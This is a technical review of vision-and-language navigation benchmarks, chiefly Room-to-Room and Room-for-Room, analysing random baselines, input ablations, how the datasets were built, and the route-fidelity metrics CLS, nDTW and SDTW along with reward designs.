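### Using the shortest-path rule openly

In *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021) treated the shortest-path rule as useful information instead of a bias to remove. If every route is a shortest path, the start and the goal almost always determine the whole route, so an agent with a map only has to choose a goal.

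This makes the problem much smaller. With 4.1 links per viewpoint and four to six steps, an agent choosing one step at a time faces between 4.1⁴ and 4.1⁶ possible routes, or about 283 to 4,750. An average building has only 117 viewpoints, so it has at most 117 possible goals. The group's model computes the shortest path to each viewpoint and scores how well that path matches the instruction. It then sums the scores of all viewpoints within 3 m of each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. This uses R2R's success threshold, since stopping between several plausible goals may count as reaching any of them.

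Given the full map, the model succeeded in 76% of val seen episodes and 74% of val unseen episodes. Without the map, it relied on the agent of Fried and colleagues to first explore up to 40 viewpoints, and its success rates were 74% and 73%. When that agent explored as much but also chose the final route, it succeeded in only 39% of val unseen episodes.

The model has a map or has explored the building before choosing its route, which R2R's standard setting does not allow, so a gap of one or two points does not show that the generalisation problem is solved. Exploration also lengthened the agent's path to about 625 m per instruction on the test set, which reduced its score on success weighted by path length (SPL) to 0.01.

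Exploration alone does not explain the small gap. The searching version of Fried and colleagues' agent also explores, yet Zhou and colleagues list it at 70% on val seen and 55% on val unseen. Comparing whole routes with the instruction may make an agent rely less on habits tied to particular viewpoints, although the group did not test this directly.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the shortest-path rule is a natural part of the task because people giving directions usually choose an efficient route. This is reasonable for directions in general, but in R2R the rule has no exceptions, and a model that relies on it cannot follow instructions to take a longer route.

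Routes in datasets that break the shortest-path rule also still follow it in part. Zhou and colleagues cut the training routes of R4R and RxR into the longest pieces that were shortest paths. There was roughly one piece for every five steps in R4R and one for every four in RxR, compared with about four for every five in random routes. A version of their model that chains such pieces succeeded in 36% of R4R's val unseen episodes.

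### What counts as random

Researchers judge ablated agents partly by whether they beat chance, but the scores of "random" agents on R2R differ widely. Anderson and colleagues' random agent, which makes five forward moves, scores 16.3% on val unseen. An agent that draws its number of steps from the training paths and picks a neighbour uniformly at random at each step scores 5.2%.

Both agents travel between 9 and 10 m and finish, on average, a little over 9 m from the goal. The agent with equal probabilities often doubles back and stays near its start. The other keeps going in roughly one direction, so it finishes either well away from the goal or close to it, and only the close finishes raise the success rate.

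Yu and colleagues report 12% for random steps on val seen, which is higher than the 5.0% for equal probabilities on the same set. They describe the random agent in their results table as using the edge counts, so it may have favoured common edges, which would explain the difference.

The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. The images-only agent that scored 13.3% in unseen buildings did worse than an agent that makes five forward moves, but more than twice as well as one that chooses each step with equal probability. Later papers have tended to report the five-move baseline. *Towards Learning a Generic Agent for Vision-and-Language Navigation via Pre-training* (2020), for example, lists it at 16%. This baseline is harder to beat, but it does not measure pure chance.

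### Whether newer agents need both inputs

Removing an input usually does lower the score. It did for the student-forcing agent in unseen buildings, and for every agent Krantz and colleagues ablated when they rebuilt R2R without the navigation graph. But their agent without instructions still succeeded in 17% of val unseen episodes, compared with 20% for the full agent, so reading the instruction added only 3 points. Removing depth, the measured distance to surfaces, cut the success rate to 1% or less.

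In these experiments, researchers removed the instruction or the images and then retrained the agent. The results show how much a network can achieve with the remaining input, but not what a normally trained agent relies on. To test that, researchers have to change the input of an already trained agent, for instance by giving it only the last five words of an instruction. But the agent may then fail simply because it has never encountered such input before.

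Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, took this approach with four recent agents. All four build on vision-language models, large networks that have already learned from images and text before any navigation training, and all move without the navigation graph. The group blurred a growing share of each agent's stored images, starting with the oldest, on part of val unseen. Success rates are in per cent:

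| Agent | No blurring | 50% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

The agents still performed fairly well after losing half of their visual memory, but not after losing nearly all of it. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 134 episodes. A sample of that size would give each percentage a standard error of about 4 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

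The group also deleted one, three or five words at a time from the instructions and checked whether the agent's next movements changed. AwareVLN's movements stayed the same in 48% of cases, compared with 3% for NaVILA. This does not mean that AwareVLN ignores its instructions, because an agent may be able to work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence. When the group replaced words with their opposites, NaVILA reacted strongly near the start of a route and much less later on. Makowski and colleagues conclude that the agents use images, instructions and memory together. The agents were also about as sensitive to parts of the image that people considered irrelevant as to the relevant parts, and the group lists shortcuts among the possible reasons.

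Their study does not report how often these newer agents reach the goal without an instruction. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026) describes tests that come closer to this, also on R2R instructions without the navigation graph. One reverses the first turn in 82 instructions, which should send an agent the other way if it follows the instruction. Another keeps only the final step of 174 instructions but leaves the goal where it was. An agent that succeeds just as often with the shortened version did not need the directions for the rest of the route.

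## Room-for-Room: joining paths and instructions end to end

Room-to-Room (R2R) has only short, direct paths, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is following the described route or just heading for the goal. Longer, less direct routes would distinguish the two, but people would normally have to write new instructions for them.

Many R2R paths end where others begin. In 2019, a team at Google Research joined such paths in pairs, along with their instructions, to create Room-for-Room (R4R).

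*Stay on the Path* justifies this partly by cost, since joining produces "long, twisty paths" without paying anyone to write new instructions or relying on error-prone machine-written ones. At R2R's pace, writing three new instructions for each of R4R's roughly 31,000 joined paths would have taken about 6,900 hours, even if a route twice as long took no longer to describe. The paper also gives cases in which the route itself matters, such as a game where the directions lead around a trap, or a rescue robot whose direct path crosses an area that might collapse.

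### How the joining works

Take two R2R paths in the same building, A = (a₁, …, a_m) and B = (b₁, …, b_n), where each letter stands for a viewpoint. The rule joins A to B if the end of A is close enough to the start of B:

d(a_m, b₁) < d_th

Here d is the distance along the navigation graph and d_th is a fixed limit. The joined path is

R = (a₁, …, a_m, c₁, …, c_k, b₁, …, b_n)

where the c's are the viewpoints on the shortest path from the end of A to the start of B. If B starts exactly where A ends, there are no c's. The order matters, because joining B to A would require the end of B to be near the start of A.

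R4R joins every instruction for path A with every instruction for path B, so two paths with three instructions each produce 3 × 3 = 9 combined instructions for one route.

*Stay on the Path* gives the limit only as a symbol. *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 3 m, which is also R2R's threshold for success. With that limit, an agent at the start of B would already count as having reached the end of A. Later datasets made in the same way have stricter limits. *BabyWalk* uses 0.5 m for its longer joined routes. Neighbouring panoramas are 2.25 m apart on average, so this nearly requires A to end at the viewpoint where B starts.

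The published rule compares only positions, not the direction the agent faces when it finishes A, although R2R fixes the starting direction for each path.

In one of the paper's examples, the first instruction sends the agent left down a narrow hall beside an office, then out through the exit door, where it should wait. The second begins "Turn around and enter the bedroom," then sends the agent across the room, to the left and into a doorway, where it should stop. Neither instruction mentions the short stretch that connects the two paths.

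To follow the whole route, the agent has to leave through the exit door, ignore the instruction to wait, cover the connecting stretch without directions, and then turn around. The direction it arrives from determines whether turning around leaves it facing the bedroom. The person who wrote the second instruction assumed a particular starting view and did not know about the exit door.

### How much of R4R is new

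The table gives the size of each split. The number of joined paths is the number of instructions divided by nine. The last two columns are averages.

| Split | Instructions | Joined paths | R2R paths available | Route length | Shortest distance from start to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 233,613 | 25,957 | 4,675 | 20.6 m | 10.5 m |
| Val seen | 1,035 | 115 | 340 | 20.4 m | 11.1 m |
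| Val unseen | 45,162 | 5,018 | 783 | 20.2 m | 10.1 m |

R4R routes are twice as long as R2R routes, but their goals are only slightly farther from the start. In the val unseen split, the average shortest distance from start to goal is 10.1 m in R4R and 9.5 m in R2R. The extra length comes almost entirely from bends and detours, as the designers intended.

The division by nine is exact for all three splits, but the training figure may be slightly too high because a few R2R paths have a fourth instruction. A pair that includes one of these paths produces 12 joined instructions instead of nine. If R4R used all 14 extra instructions in common versions of R2R's training set, they would inflate the count by about 50 joined paths, or 0.2%.

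Copies of R4R also differ slightly, because researchers can generate the dataset with a program that the Google team released. *BabyWalk* lists 233,532 instructions for training and 45,234 for val unseen. Both numbers are also divisible by nine, and they correspond to nine fewer joined paths in training and eight more in val unseen.

A different discrepancy is almost certainly a misprint. *Stay on the Path* lists 2,249 instructions for R2R's val unseen set, but Anderson and colleagues list 2,349, as does *Improving Cross-Modal Alignment in Vision Language Navigation via Syntactic Information* (2021). The higher figure is three times 783, while 2,249 is not divisible by three.

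R4R combines R2R's existing paths and instructions in new ways, without adding buildings or human-written sentences. On average, each val unseen instruction from R2R occurs in 38 of R4R's joined instructions. A path that ends on a landing where many others begin will be in many pairs, while one that ends in a remote corner may be in none.

R4R uses the same 11 unseen buildings as R2R and makes its routes by joining pairs of R2R's 783 paths through them. Good scores on both benchmarks are therefore not independent evidence that an agent can cope with new buildings. An R4R score can show whether the agent manages a longer, less direct route through those buildings, described by two joined instructions.

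The reuse also makes R4R scores look more precise than they are. For an agent that succeeds in 26% of val unseen episodes, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points if all 45,162 instructions were independent trials, but 1.6 points if only the 783 underlying paths count as independent. A lead of half a point on R4R may therefore be due to chance.

R4R's val seen split has the opposite problem: it is tiny. Both halves of a joined path must come from the same building, so the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of paths there. R2R's training set has about 14 times as many paths as val seen in the same buildings, and so nearly 200 times as many possible pairs. In R4R, the training set has 226 times as many joined paths as val seen.

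The 115 joined paths in R4R's val seen split use at most 230 R2R paths, so at least 110 of R2R's 340 val seen paths do not appear in R4R. With 115 trials, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a five-point change in R4R's seen-unseen gap could easily be noise.

### Why there is no test set

R2R has a test set of 18 further buildings, but its goals are secret. The joining program needs the first path's endpoint to decide whether another path can follow it, and the rest of both routes to produce a reference path for scoring. Researchers outside the R2R team have neither for the test buildings. *VLN-CE Dataset*, the download page for the later version of R2R without the navigation graph, also provides correct actions and positions for every split except test.

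The R2R server cannot fill the gap because it scores single R2R paths. Researchers therefore report R4R results on val unseen, which they can also consult while developing their agents. *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule* (2020), for example, describes choosing training settings on val unseen and then reports R4R results on the same split. This practice is common, but it tends to make scores somewhat optimistic because designers pick the version of the agent that does best in the val unseen buildings, even though the agent has not trained in them.

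### Stop signs in the middle

R2R instructions usually end with an order to stop or wait somewhere. When R4R joins two of these instructions, the first order stays in the middle, even though the agent should keep walking at that point.

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make agents follow instructions piece by piece. For R2R, they had people match short pieces of each instruction, such as "enter through the glass door", to the viewpoints they describe. They then gave four existing agents a module that shows the agent one piece at a time and decides when to move on to the next. To apply this to R4R, they joined the lists of pieces from the two instructions. The viewpoints connecting the two paths matched no piece, so they assigned them to the first piece of the second instruction.

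The module did not bring the large improvement Hong and colleagues had hoped for, and it changed one agent's behaviour drastically. Without the module, this agent travelled 39.7 m on average in val unseen and succeeded in 31.2% of episodes. With it, the agent travelled only 7.8 m and succeeded in 21.5%. R4R routes average about 20 m, so the agent can rarely have completed the second half. Hong and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the agent follows instructions much better, because its route matched the reference path more closely by one measure. A simpler explanation is that the agent may have stopped at the first instruction to stop, which would also account for the short distance.

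The problem does not affect every design equally, since two of the other agents still travelled more than 26 m with the module. Hong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their R2R annotations were unsuitable for R4R without changes. They suggested deleting the final piece of the first instruction, which tells the agent to stop, and having a speaker model write a new piece for the stretch connecting the two paths.

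An agent trained on R4R can learn to ignore the first "stop" and obey the last. This would raise its R4R score, but the habit is specific to joined instructions. A person giving directions for a long route would normally mention a halfway stop only if the listener was supposed to stop there.

*BabyWalk* describes a related difficulty. Its agent also follows an instruction in pieces, which a program identifies using punctuation, verbs and object names. The program attaches a sentence beginning with "stop" or "wait" to the one before it, but has no information about where one R2R instruction ends and the next begins. The paper suggests that this may make the pieces less accurate in R4R than in R2R.

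The connection between the two paths, which neither instruction describes, is a smaller problem. Two R2R training paths of average length total 19.8 m, and the average joined path is 20.6 m, which leaves about 0.8 m for the connection. The same calculation for val unseen gives 1.2 m. These are estimates, since some R2R paths occur in more pairs than others, but they suggest that the connection is typically no more than one move. A single wrong move can still matter if it takes the agent through the wrong door.

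Joining paths has one advantage for testing whether an agent follows directions, because the first writer's goal becomes a point in the middle of the route. R2R's guidelines treated that goal as more important than the path, and the instruction usually describes it with some care. Each half is still a shortest path, though, so an agent could go directly to the first goal and then directly to the second without attending to the details in between.

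### Doubling back

The joining rule allows B to return the way A came. A reference path can therefore pass through the same viewpoint twice, which never happens on a shortest path. Suppose A leads from a bedroom through a hallway to the kitchen, and B leads from the kitchen back through the hallway to a bathroom. The agent should continue to the kitchen the first time it reaches the hallway and turn off to the bathroom the second time. To do this, it has to both recognise the hallway and keep track of how far it has got in the instruction.

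Room-for-Room reference paths can pass through the same viewpoint more than once, and training has to account for this. *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule* describes a training method that counts the agent's visits to a viewpoint. On the second visit, the agent learns the action that follows the viewpoint's second appearance in the reference path. If the agent visits the viewpoint more often than the reference path does, it learns the action that follows the last appearance.

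This makes R4R a better test of memory than R2R, but it includes some routes that nobody would ask for. Designers of later datasets have deliberately excluded such routes. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) joins two to four paths from R2R and other datasets, with at most 1 m between the end of one and the start of the next. It also requires the whole route to be less than 1.3 times as long as the shortest path from start to goal. In R4R's val unseen set, the average route is twice as long as the average shortest path, so this limit would probably remove most of the dataset. It would also remove the detours that help show whether an agent follows the described route.

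### Goals near the start

A route that doubles back can finish close to where it began. In R2R, the start and goal are always at least 5 m apart, but R4R has no minimum, and some of its routes end exactly where they start. On these routes, an agent could succeed without moving, while an agent that walks the full route correctly scores 0 on success weighted by path length (SPL), because the shortest path from start to goal is 0 m long.

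Nearby goals might also explain a surprising result in *Stay on the Path*. R4R routes are twice as long as R2R's, yet a random agent that picks each neighbour with equal probability succeeds more than twice as often on them in unseen buildings:

| | R2R val unseen | R4R val unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from start to goal | 9.5 m | 10.1 m |
| Average distance travelled | 9.3 m | 23.6 m |
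| Average distance from goal at the end | 9.3 m | 10.4 m |
| Success rate | 5.2% | 13.8% |

The difference is almost the same on val seen, where the success rates are 5.0% and 13.1%, so it is unlikely to be caused by something peculiar to the 11 unseen buildings.

Goals in R4R are not closer to the start on average than those in R2R. If nearby goals explain the random agent's higher success rate on R4R, the distances must be more spread out, with some goals very near the start and others far away. The agent's results fit this explanation. On average, it finishes slightly farther from the goal on R4R than on R2R, but it finishes within 3 m of the goal much more often.

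A rough calculation suggests that nearby goals explain only part of the random agent's higher success rate on R4R. Suppose the agent succeeds 5.2% of the time when the goal is at least 5 m away, as in R2R. Even if it always reached closer goals, they would have to make up 9% of R4R episodes to raise the average to 13.8%. It would often miss them, because it wanders for more than 20 m. If 20% of the goals were close, it would have to reach 48% of them, which seems too high for random steps in a building of ordinary size.

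The longer walk could also help by giving the agent time to reach more distant goals, but only up to a point. An average building has 117 viewpoints on 517 m² of floor, so a circle of radius 3 m contains about six of them. An agent that had wandered long enough to be almost anywhere would finish within 3 m of the goal about 5% of the time.

A random agent's chance of success is much higher in a small building, and R4R may contain a larger share of routes from small buildings than R2R does. If two buildings have the same number of R2R paths, the one with fewer viewpoints will have more paths that end near the start of another, and so more joined paths. The published averages cannot show how much each cause contributes, but scoring the random agent separately by building and by distance from start to goal would.

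Whatever the cause, a success on R4R is weaker evidence of skill than a success on R2R, because an agent is more likely to succeed by chance on R4R. The first trained agents succeeded in 24% to 29% of R4R's val unseen episodes, only about twice the random agent's rate.

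## Scoring the route as well as the destination

Neither success rate (SR) nor success weighted by path length (SPL) checks which route an agent took, so *Stay on the Path* introduced a route score called coverage weighted by length score (CLS) along with Room-for-Room (R4R). Later in 2019, *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues) proposed two more, nDTW and SDTW.

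All three compare the agent's route Q with the reference path R. They measure distances d along the navigation graph and use R2R's 3 m success threshold, d_th, as the scale for judging how far the route deviates.

### Counting wrong moves

An older score, success weighted by edit distance (SED), treats each route as a list of moves. The edit distance ED is the smallest number of moves that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other:

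SED = S × (1 − ED / number of moves in the longer list)

S is the same success term as in SPL. If the reference path has five moves and the agent makes only the first, it misses four and scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, provided the episode counts as a success.

SED counts each move as either right or wrong, so it penalises small errors as much as large ones. An agent that walks alongside the reference path, one viewpoint to the side, shares no moves with it and scores 0. *Stay on the Path* illustrates this with two routes that both have an SED of 0, although one stays close to the reference path (CLS 0.89) and the other does not (CLS 0.48).

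### CLS: coverage and length

CLS starts from path coverage (PC), which measures how near the agent came to each viewpoint r on the reference path:

PC = (1/|R|) Σ exp(−d(r, Q) / d_th)

Here |R| is the number of viewpoints on the reference path, and d(r, Q) is the distance from r to the nearest viewpoint on the agent's route. A viewpoint the agent visited contributes 1, one it missed by 3 m contributes 0.37, and one it missed by 6 m contributes 0.14.

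With coverage alone, an agent could get a perfect score by walking through every room in the building. CLS therefore also takes length into account. An agent that covered half of the reference path should have walked about half its length, so the expected length is

EPL = PC × PL(R)

where PL is the length of a route in metres. The length score (LS) is 1 when the agent walked exactly that far, and lower otherwise:

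LS = EPL / (EPL + |EPL − PL(Q)|)

CLS = PC × LS

When the agent walks further than expected, LS simplifies to EPL / PL(Q), which keeps falling as the route grows. But LS never drops below 0.5 when the agent walks too little, even if the agent doesn't move at all. Coverage therefore has to provide the rest of the penalty for a short route.

### nDTW and SDTW: matching the routes in order

Dynamic time warping (DTW), long used in speech processing, compares two sequences that may proceed at different speeds. For navigation, it pairs the viewpoints on one route with those on the other. The routes' first viewpoints must be paired with each other, as must their last, and the pairing can never go backwards along either route, but one viewpoint can be paired with several. The DTW distance is the smallest total distance between paired viewpoints that these rules allow.

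A program can find this sum without trying every pairing. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of pairing the first i viewpoints of the reference path with the first j of the agent's route. Then

C(i, j) = d(r_i, q_j) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

and the last entry in the table is the DTW cost. Ilharco and colleagues divide it by the number of viewpoints on the reference path and by the threshold, then convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

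nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × d_th))

SDTW = S × nDTW

The n in nDTW stands for normalised. SDTW gives zero to any agent that misses the goal, and Ilharco and colleagues recommend it as the single summary measure for leaderboards.

### A route that doubles back

Suppose viewpoints A, B, C and D lie 2 m apart in a line, and the reference path is A-B-C-D-C-B. The agent should walk to D and back to B, a distance of 10 m, but the goal is only 2 m from the start.

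An agent that walks from A to B and stops has visited A and B, missed C by 2 m and missed D by 4 m. Since the reference path passes through B and C twice, its six viewpoints contribute 1, 1, 0.51, 0.26, 0.51 and 1, for an average coverage of 0.715. The expected length is 7.15 m, but the agent walked 2 m:

LS = 7.15 / (7.15 + 5.15) = 0.58

CLS = 0.715 × 0.58 = 0.42

For nDTW, the cheapest pairing matches A with A and everything after it with B. The distances are 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 8 m:

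nDTW = exp(−8 / (6 × 3)) = 0.64

The same steps give the scores for other routes:

| Agent's route | SR | SPL | SED | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at A | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| A-B | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A-B-C-D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0 |
| A-B-C-D-C-D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A-B-C-D-C-B | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

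SPL is highest for the two agents that skip nearly every step, and only 0.2 for the agent that follows them all. That agent scores highest on nDTW and ties for highest on CLS.

The scores are not percentages of the route completed. The A-B agent made one move out of five, yet its nDTW is 0.64, because missing a viewpoint by 2 m lowers the score only a little when the threshold is 3 m. The score also depends on how |R| is interpreted. Wang and colleagues' survey gives the same formula but describes |R| as the length of the reference trajectory. Reading that as 10 m instead of six viewpoints would raise the score for the same route to 0.77.

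### Loops, order and spacing

*Stay on the Path* requires a metric to give a perfect score only to the reference path. CLS meets this requirement if both routes start in the same place and the reference path never returns to a viewpoint, but R4R paths can return to one. In the fourth row of the table, the agent ends at D, 4 m from the goal, but has a CLS of 1.0 because it visited every viewpoint and walked exactly 10 m, the only things CLS measures.

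A loop shows the problem more plainly. Take a square with sides of 2 m and a reference path A-B-C-D-A. An agent that walks it the wrong way round, A-D-C-B-A, covers every viewpoint over the same 8 m, so its CLS is 1.0. DTW has to match the routes in order. The cheapest pairing matches B with D and D with B, each 4 m apart along the graph:

nDTW = exp(−8 / (5 × 3)) = 0.59

Ilharco and colleagues give the example of a robot that should pick up a newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. If the robot goes to the bedroom first, it won't have the newspaper to leave there.

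Ilharco and colleagues also describe nDTW as insensitive to how densely the viewpoints lie along a route. This holds only if both routes have similar spacing. If the reference path is just A-B, 2 m long, and an agent walks it perfectly in steps of 0.25 m, DTW must pair all nine of the agent's positions with A or B. The distances between the pairs total 4 m, so nDTW is exp(−4 / 6), or 0.51. Researchers who let agents move in small steps therefore need a reference path whose points are similarly close together.

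### Which score agrees with people

To compare the scores with human judgement, Ilharco and colleagues generated random paths on a roughly square grid of 15 × 15 points. Nine people saw sets of paths, each with one reference path and five alternatives. They ranked the alternatives by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to take the reference path. The study covered 505 sets, giving 2,525 pairs of a reference path and an alternative.

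The group then checked, set by set, which of two scores correlated better with the human ranking, and discarded ties. They compared nDTW with scores that do not require success, and SDTW with scores that do:

| Comparison | Sets where the DTW score agreed better | Sets where the other score agreed better |
|---|---|---|
| nDTW and navigation error | 254 | 9 |
| nDTW and CLS | 162 | 46 |
| SDTW and SPL | 219 | 17 |
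| SDTW and SED | 213 | 26 |

Navigation error measures only the final distance from the goal, so it was bound to do badly when people were comparing whole paths. The comparison with CLS is more informative, and nDTW did better than CLS in 78% of the sets that were not ties.

The study shows that nDTW matches people's judgements of how similar two paths are. It does not show that an agent with a higher nDTW has understood an instruction better, because participants saw no instructions, rooms or walls, and were told that the robot was supposed to follow the reference path exactly.

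### Paying an agent to reach the goal or to follow the route

*Stay on the Path* also used CLS in training. The paper rebuilt an agent called Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, which takes panoramas as input. The agent learns by imitating the reference paths and by reinforcement, in which it tries its own routes and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. Reinforcement gradually replaces imitation during training.

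They trained one version with a goal reward. Before the end of an episode, each move from s(t) to s(t+1) earns the progress made towards the goal g:

reward = d(s(t), g) − d(s(t+1), g)

Stopping within 3 m of the goal earns 1 more. The other version received a fidelity reward, which pays nothing until the end and then

reward = 1[success] + CLS

On the line of four viewpoints, an agent that goes from A to B and stops earns a goal reward of 3 (2 for progress and 1 for success). An agent that follows every step earns 2, loses 4 while walking away from B, earns 4 on the way back and gets 1 for success, which also totals 3. The goal reward therefore doesn't distinguish between the two routes, except that training gives later rewards less weight, which favours the short cut. With the fidelity reward, the short cut earns 1.42 and the full route earns 2.

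In R4R's unseen buildings, the agent trained with the fidelity reward followed the described route much more closely than the agent trained with the goal reward, scoring 34.6 on CLS (out of 100) compared with 20.4. It succeeded slightly less often (26.1% compared with 28.6%) but finished a little nearer to the goal on average (a navigation error of 8.08 m compared with 8.45 m). The fidelity reward includes CLS, so some of the gain in CLS is expected. The improvement in navigation error is some evidence of a wider benefit, but it is small.

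On Room-to-Room (R2R), the two agents barely differed. In unseen buildings, the agent trained with the goal reward had a success rate of 41.1% and a CLS of 47.4, compared with 40.8% and 50.9 for the agent trained with the fidelity reward. This makes sense because an agent that heads straight for the goal of an R2R path is usually on the reference path anyway.

A later experiment with stronger agents gave a similar result on R2R. In *VLN BERT*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020) added an nDTW reward and a penalty for walking away from the goal after reaching it. Success in unseen buildings rose from 58.3% to 58.7% for one agent and from 62.2% to 62.8% for the other, and SPL rose by about a point for both. They concluded that the new reward contributed only slightly to their agents' overall improvement.

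Rewarding fidelity to the route did not narrow the gap between seen and unseen buildings on R4R. With the goal reward, CLS was 40.4 in seen buildings and 20.4 in unseen ones, a gap of 20.0 points. With the fidelity reward, the scores were 55.3 and 34.6, a gap of 20.7. The fidelity reward changed the agent's training objective, and CLS rose by about the same amount in both kinds of building. R4R's val seen split is too small to rule out a change of a few points in the gap.

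### Keeping only the last five words

If an agent follows the route because it has read the instruction, removing most of the instruction should make it stray. *Stay on the Path* reports a test of this in which the two agents trained with full instructions, then received only the last five tokens (roughly, words) or no instruction. In the R4R example about the exit door and the bedroom, the last five words are "doorway leading out and stop", which partly describe the final goal but not how to get there.

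These are the results in R4R's unseen buildings, with success in per cent:

| Reward in training | Instruction at test | SR | CLS | Average distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Full | 28.6 | 20.4 | 32.5 m |
| Goal | Last five words | 23.4 | 20.4 | 29.5 m |
| Goal | None | 19.0 | 17.4 | 34.0 m |
| Fidelity | Full | 26.1 | 34.6 | 28.5 m |
| Fidelity | Last five words | 18.9 | 25.3 | 25.5 m |
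| Fidelity | None | 15.5 | 23.0 | 22.8 m |
| Random agent | None | 13.8 | 22.3 | 23.6 m |

Removing the rest of the instruction left the first agent's CLS at 20.4 but lowered the second agent's by 9.3 points. The paper concludes that the fidelity reward makes an agent rely more on language.

The second agent's results support this well. The first agent's are harder to interpret because, even with the full instruction, its CLS was below that of an agent taking random steps, so the score had little room to fall. It also walked 32.5 m on routes that average about 20 m, which CLS penalises heavily. With only the last five words, it walked 3 m less, which would have raised its CLS slightly and could have hidden a small loss of coverage. But its success rate fell by 5.2 points with the last five words and by 9.6 with none, so it had been making some use of the instruction.

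On R2R, both agents did much worse without most of the instruction. The goal-reward agent's CLS fell from 47.4 with the full instruction to 35.1 with only the last five words and 26.1 with none, and its success rate fell from 41.1% to 22.2% and 13.0%. The last five words gave about a third of the improvement in success rate that the full instruction gave. This suggests that recognising where to stop matters a good deal on R2R, although the rest of the instruction mattered more.

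As a check on whether unfamiliar input was responsible, the agents also received full instructions for other routes, which have a normal length but the wrong content. The results were similar to those with no instruction, which makes the no-instruction results more convincing. The check gives less support to the five-word results, because the agents were not tested with five irrelevant words.

### A second experiment with a much smaller difference

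Ilharco and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the first paper, repeated the comparison with their own implementation. Their goal reward also gives credit for progress at each step, but it subtracts 1 for a failure instead of giving nothing. Their fidelity reward uses nDTW instead of CLS and credits each step according to how much it raised the agent's nDTW. A successful agent then receives a bonus of up to 1 at the end, depending on how close it is to the goal.

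The table compares the two experiments in unseen buildings. In each pair of numbers, the agent with the goal reward comes first and the agent with the fidelity reward second:

| Experiment | Dataset | SR | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stay on the Path* | R2R | 41.1 / 40.8 | 32.7 / 35.1 | 47.4 / 50.9 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | R2R | 43.7 / 44.4 | 38.4 / 41.4 | 53.5 / 57.5 |
| *Stay on the Path* | R4R | 28.6 / 26.1 | 10.2 / 7.7 | 20.4 / 34.6 |
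| Ilharco and colleagues | R4R | 28.7 / 28.5 | 15.0 / 21.4 | 33.4 / 35.4 |

On R4R, the 14.2-point difference in CLS shrank to 2.0 in the second experiment. The agents with the fidelity reward scored almost the same in both experiments (34.6 and 35.4), while the agents with the goal reward rose from 20.4 to 33.4. The large difference in the first experiment therefore depended on the unusually poor scores of the goal-reward agents.

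Another result from the first experiment supports the same conclusion. A version of the agent of Fried and colleagues, trained on R4R without the goal or fidelity reward, had a CLS of 29.6, compared with 20.4 for the goal-reward agent. The two agents differ in design, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that an agent without a fidelity reward does not necessarily score as low as 20.4.

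The contrast between the datasets also disappears in the second experiment. In the first, the fidelity reward raised CLS by 3.5 points on R2R and 14.2 on R4R, as one would expect if R4R revealed a weakness that R2R hid. In the second, it raised CLS by 4.0 points on R2R and only 2.0 on R4R. On nDTW, the metric the agent was rewarded for, the gains were 3.9 points on R2R and 3.5 on R4R.

Both papers argue that SPL is misleading on R4R, but from opposite results. In the first, the agent with the goal reward had the higher SPL despite its much lower CLS. In the second, the agent with the fidelity reward scored 6.4 points higher on SPL, which Ilharco and colleagues attribute to the lengths of its routes rather than their fidelity. The argument against SPL on R4R doesn't depend on either result because it follows from the formula, as the route that doubles back shows.

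The safest reading is that a fidelity reward helps an agent keep to the route by a few points. The evidence for a larger benefit comes from a single comparison. The two experiments differ in their code and in both rewards, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. The last-five-words result is similarly uncertain, because its most striking part concerns the poorly performing goal-reward agent, and Ilharco and colleagues did not repeat the test with their better one.

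Later readers could easily miss the disagreement. *Evolving Graphical Planner* (Deng, Narasimhan and Russakovsky, 2020) lists the two agents in a results table with CLS scores of 20.4 and 34.6 from the first experiment and nDTW scores of 26.9 and 30.4 from the second. A note gives the source of the nDTW figures, but each row still combines scores from two separately trained agents, so comparing a new method with a full row does not compare it with any single agent.

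The random agent's SED scores in the second experiment must be wrong, because of an error in either the calculation or the reporting. SED is the success score multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so an agent's average SED cannot exceed its success rate. But the random agent is reported to have an SED of 16.5 with a success rate of 13.7% on R4R, and an SED of 5.8 with a success rate of 5.1% on R2R. Ilharco and colleagues criticise SED because the random agent's R4R score is higher than those of the two trained agents (9.6 and 9.4). The example of the agent walking alongside the reference path is a better argument against SED.

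### How closely successful agents follow the route

SDTW equals nDTW for a success and 0 for a failure. Dividing an agent's average SDTW by its success rate therefore gives its average nDTW in the episodes where it succeeded. The scores of Ilharco and colleagues for unseen buildings give these averages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Agent | R2R | R4R |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71 | 30 |
| Goal reward | 83 | 40 |
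| Fidelity reward | 86 | 44 |

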